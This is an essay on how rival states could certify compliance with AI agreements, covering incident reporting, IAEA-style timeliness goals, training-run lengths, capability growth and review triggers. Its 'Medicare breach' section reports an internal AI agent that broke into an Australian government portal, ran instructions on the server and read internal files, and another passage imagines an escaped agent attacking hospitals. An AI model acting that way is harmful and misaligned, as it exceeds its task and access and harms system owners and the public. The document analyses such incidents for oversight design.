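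There is a case for including at least some safety work in the bargain. Neither side has a reason to accept a limit it dislikes unless it gets something in return. McGuire wants safety agreements that constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's, although he too would leave export controls out of the talks. If chips are unavailable, joint research is one of the few benefits a government can offer in exchange for such limits. Safety research can also help a rival in other ways. A method that makes a model follow instructions reliably makes it more useful to an army, and joint testing of an unreleased model may reveal how its developer built it.

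Which cooperation A makes conditional on B's compliance should depend on whether A still benefits from sharing when B cheats. A usually still benefits from warning B that an AI agent has escaped and is attacking hospitals, because the agent may attack A's hospitals next. The same is usually true of sharing basic methods for testing whether a model will help to make a weapon. A often won't benefit from continuing joint work that gives B access to A's unpublished models or large amounts of computing power, and could reasonably suspend it after a breach.

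This separation needs explicit protection. In July 2024 China suspended talks with the United States on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. Either government might treat an AI warning channel the same way. A and B could agree to keep the channel open after decertification, whatever the reason for decertification.

They would also have to decide how to use what they learn through it. B's certificate may require it to report incidents, and A could penalise B for hiding one. But if A also used B's honest reports to justify withholding chips, B would report less. For this reason, aviation authorities often protect pilots who report their own mistakes. An AI agreement could similarly bar A from decertifying B solely because of an incident that B reported on time, but let A act on evidence from other sources.

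## How often to certify

If A issues certificates only on 1 March, it will take almost eleven months to judge compliance after an incident that B reports in April. Governments choose yearly certificates mostly for administrative reasons. Legislatures approve spending yearly, and the Pressler Amendment required, for each fiscal year of military aid, a new finding on whether Pakistan had a nuclear bomb. Reporting is also yearly, and the IAEA, for example, writes an annual plan of its safeguards work in each state.

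More frequent checks also take up more of inspectors' time and interrupt more work at the sites. In *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) connect this burden with the practice under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where regular inspections normally take place no more than three times in ten years. They say cost was also the main reason the United States and Russia did not extend START I, their detailed nuclear arms treaty, in 2009. The two countries negotiated a replacement with less demanding inspections.

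None of these reasons has much to do with how quickly a breach becomes dangerous, which should matter most in choosing the interval.

### How the IAEA sets its intervals

The IAEA estimates the "conversion time", which is how long a state that had secretly removed nuclear material would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, assuming that the state has already built the necessary plants, tested the process and made the bomb's other components.

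| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same materials as oxides, other compounds or fresh fuel | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, and thorium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The goals in the last column, from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary, determined how often inspectors had to confirm that nobody had suddenly removed a bomb's worth of material. The 2022 edition has the same conversion times, but its chapter on safeguards concepts no longer lists the three goals. The IAEA now plans inspections state by state, taking into account each country's nuclear industry and how well it cooperates. *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards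 culture* (Bytchkov and Carlson, 2024) describes this as replacing uniform criteria, though inspectors still rely mainly on those criteria in states without an individual plan.

The old goals were a compromise. A state that took plutonium metal just after a monthly inspection could have shaped it into bomb parts well before the next one. The IAEA also missed some of them. In 2000 it fully met the timeliness goals at 85 per cent of facilities with material usable in bombs, and partly met them at another 7 per cent, according to the American think tank FDD (2017).

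The interval also depends on what counts as a dangerous amount. The IAEA's figure is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. *Adequacy of IAEA's safeguards for achieving timely detection* repeats an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, that these amounts are about eight times too large. If so, a state that removed material gradually would have enough for a bomb much sooner than the IAEA assumes. Similarly, a lower compute threshold takes less time to reach. In the first section's example, 100,000 chips needed about 290 days for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but they would need only seven hours for one of 10²⁴.

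### How long B needs for a secret training run

For B's promise about training runs, the nearest equivalent of the conversion time is the length of a run. Like the IAEA, A should assume that everything else is ready, which here means B's chips, code and data.

Large training runs often took up to 90 days around the time of Meta's Llama 3 (2024), according to a comment from Epoch AI in *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*. They have probably become longer since. Epoch AI estimated from 38 frontier models that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

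This growth should eventually stop, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods. Suppose that chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *r* a year. A run that lasts *L* years and has to end on a fixed date must start *L* years earlier, with the technology of that time. What it achieves is therefore proportional to

*L* × e^(−*rL*),

which is greatest when *L* = 1/*r*. Epoch AI's central estimates are a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms and a 1.35-fold improvement in the computing power that a dollar buys. That makes *r* about 1.4 and the best length about 8.6 months. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length would fall to 5.7 months. Faster progress would thus leave A less time to catch a run.

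Annual certification is too infrequent for runs of any of these lengths. B could start a 90-day run on 2 March, the day after A signs, and use the finished model for nine months before A's next decision. With quarterly certificates, A's next decision would come on 1 June, just after the run ended. A would get two quarterly decisions while it could still stop the training only if the run lasted eight or nine months.

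### How much models change between certificates

A breach that A misses also becomes more serious if models improve quickly. The most widely used measure of the pace is METR's time horizon. In METR's original chart, the length of task that models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If the doubling time is *D* months, task length grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*D*) in *t* months:

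| Doubling time | Growth in one month | In three months | In six months | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |
| 4 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 8 months | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

If the length of tasks that the best models can do doubles every four months, models that can do eight-hour tasks when a certifier signs one annual certificate will be succeeded by models that can do 64-hour tasks by the next. With quarterly certificates, task length would rise to only about 13 hours by the next certificate. The certifier would also have to reconsider the limits on such a schedule, since a fixed compute limit permits more capable models every year.

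The four-month figure seems fairly robust as a description of METR's own tests. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, so growth over a year would be between about 6.6-fold and tenfold. The horizons of individual models were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the doubling time, and the pseudonymous author could not test for this.

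The pace may have increased recently. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If growth in task length sped up by the same factor, the table's two-month row would apply. But METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3 times, and before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR's newest results, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), include longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but others lag well behind. For instance, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the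 evaluations useful.

Task length is therefore an imperfect measure even of ability. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this measure greatly overstates what models can do in real work, because test designers prefer tasks that a computer can mark. He cites OpenAI's internal data on the length of real tasks that models completed 80 per cent of the time. That length grew far more slowly from June to October than in extrapolations of METR's chart. If he is right, A could revise its capability limits less often, but it would still need to catch a 90-day run within 90 days.

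Task length is a worse measure of danger, because a harmful act can be short. A model that can break into a government website in under an hour may be more dangerous than one that works reliably for a week but only writes accounting software.

### The Medicare breach

An OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia). The agent was an internal model without the safeguards that public models usually have, and OpenAI's researchers had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to make the portal's server carry out its instructions, read parts of internal program files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen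 patients' records.

OpenAI's security team searched billions of past agent runs and had recorded the breach by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September. That was 84 days after the breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI therefore learned of the breach at most 55 days after it happened, and took at least 29 more days to tell the agency.

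The Australian government then lost time too. The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and they first saw it almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

Suppose Australia had been certifying the United States under the incident rule in the earlier table of criteria, which allows 72 hours for a report. If OpenAI learned of the breach on 12 August, its report was due on 15 August and arrived 26 days late. Whether the United States complied would have been easy to judge, but the date of the judgement would have depended on the schedule. If the certifier learns of a breach *n* days after it happens and issues certificates every *T* days, the longest possible delay before a judgement is

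*T* + *n*.

With *n* at 84 days, the longest delay is 449 days for annual certificates and about 175 for quarterly ones. A state that can choose when to cheat will aim for the longest delay. The next table gives the delays for the Medicare breach, assuming that annual decisions fell on 1 March, quarterly ones fell on the first of March, June, September and December, and a special review took 14 days.

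| Schedule | OpenAI reports on 10 September | OpenAI reports on 15 August |
|---|---|---|
| Annual certificate | 256 days | 256 days |
| Quarterly certificate | 166 days | 75 days |
| Review after each reported incident | 98 days | 72 days |

Prompt reporting would have saved 91 days under the quarterly schedule, because the actual email arrived nine days after the September decision, but it would have made no difference under the annual schedule. Even the fastest combination takes 72 days, most of them before OpenAI noticed the breach. If OpenAI had detected the break-in and reported it on the same day, a special review could have finished on 2 July.

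### Four designs

| Design | What it costs | Failure it prevents | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual certificate alone | One round of evidence and one decision a year | Cooperation that continues for years without a review | B finishes a forbidden run and uses the model before the next decision |
| Quarterly certificates | Four rounds of evidence and four political decisions | A known breach that waits most of a year | A breach that nobody notices, and approvals that become routine |
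| Continuous monitoring with an annual judgement | Sensors, staff to investigate alarms, and more exposure of B's secrets | A breach that stays unnoticed for months | A learns of a breach in April but makes no finding until March |
| Immediate review after set events | A team on standby, and arguments about whether an event has occurred | A serious incident that waits for the next scheduled date | A breach that sets off no review because B hides it |

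A quarterly certificate would be weaker evidence of compliance than an annual one unless A also paid for more inspections. Suppose A can afford 40 inspections a year, enough to visit each of B's 40 declared sites once. If it makes ten visits before each quarterly decision, a single site in breach has a 25 per cent chance of being visited before that decision. An annual certificate could draw on all 40 visits.

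More decisions also create more chances for mistakes. The IAEA usually accepts a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent in its accounting tests. If each of A's decisions had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing an honest B, four independent decisions a year would give a 19 per cent chance of at least one wrongful refusal. To keep the yearly risk at 5 per cent, A would have to reduce the rate to about 1.3 per cent per decision. That would require a stricter standard of proof, which would let more real breaches pass.

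An official who signs a similar document every three months, with little new evidence each time, may stop examining it closely. Yearly certification does not always prevent this. Reagan and Bush used the same sentence about Pakistan three years in a row. For an official who dislikes the agreement, each deadline is another chance to end it, as it was for Trump when he had to certify Iran's compliance every 90 days. Mayhew and colleagues conclude from the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, which collapsed in 2019, that governments tend to turn their accusations into fixed positions once a compliance dispute becomes public. Governments should therefore try to settle doubts in confidential talks first, and quarterly public decisions would leave little time for those talks.

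Continuous monitoring lets A notice a breach sooner without adding political deadlines. The IAEA has done something similar in plants that extract plutonium from used fuel, where a yearly stocktake would be far too slow. *Meeting timeliness requirements in reprocessing plants* describes near-real-time accountancy, a method in use since late 1990 that tracks material while the plant is running. For AI, the equivalent sensors are still experimental, so for now A would depend on frequent data from data centre operators and short-notice visits. In either case, A needs a rule that lets it act on an alarm before the annual judgement.

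A rule could require a review after specified events. Some arms control treaties already work this way, as Mayhew and colleagues describe. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a report of chemical weapons use can start an investigation, and suspected production can lead to a challenge inspection. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for inspections where a nuclear explosion may have taken place, but it has not entered into force. Participants in a recent workshop on verifying nuclear warheads proposed extra inspections whenever declarations, routine inspections and electronic tracking disagreed. For AI, a review could begin when monitors count more chips than declared, when a run passes the compute threshold, or when an AI agent breaks into another country's systems.

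A new model should also trigger a review, which should begin when training ends and before the developer gives the model access to the internet, rather than at public release. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's announcement. Companies can use the model internally during that time, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal one.

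The treaty would also have to specify whether chip deliveries continue during a review. A ships B about 550 chips a day, so a 14-day pause would delay about 7,700. Ten reviews a year would delay about 77,000 of B's 200,000 chips, even if every review cleared B, and would give B's companies a strong reason not to report incidents. Deliveries should therefore normally continue while A investigates. A could stop them immediately in the few cases where waiting 14 days might let B finish a forbidden run.
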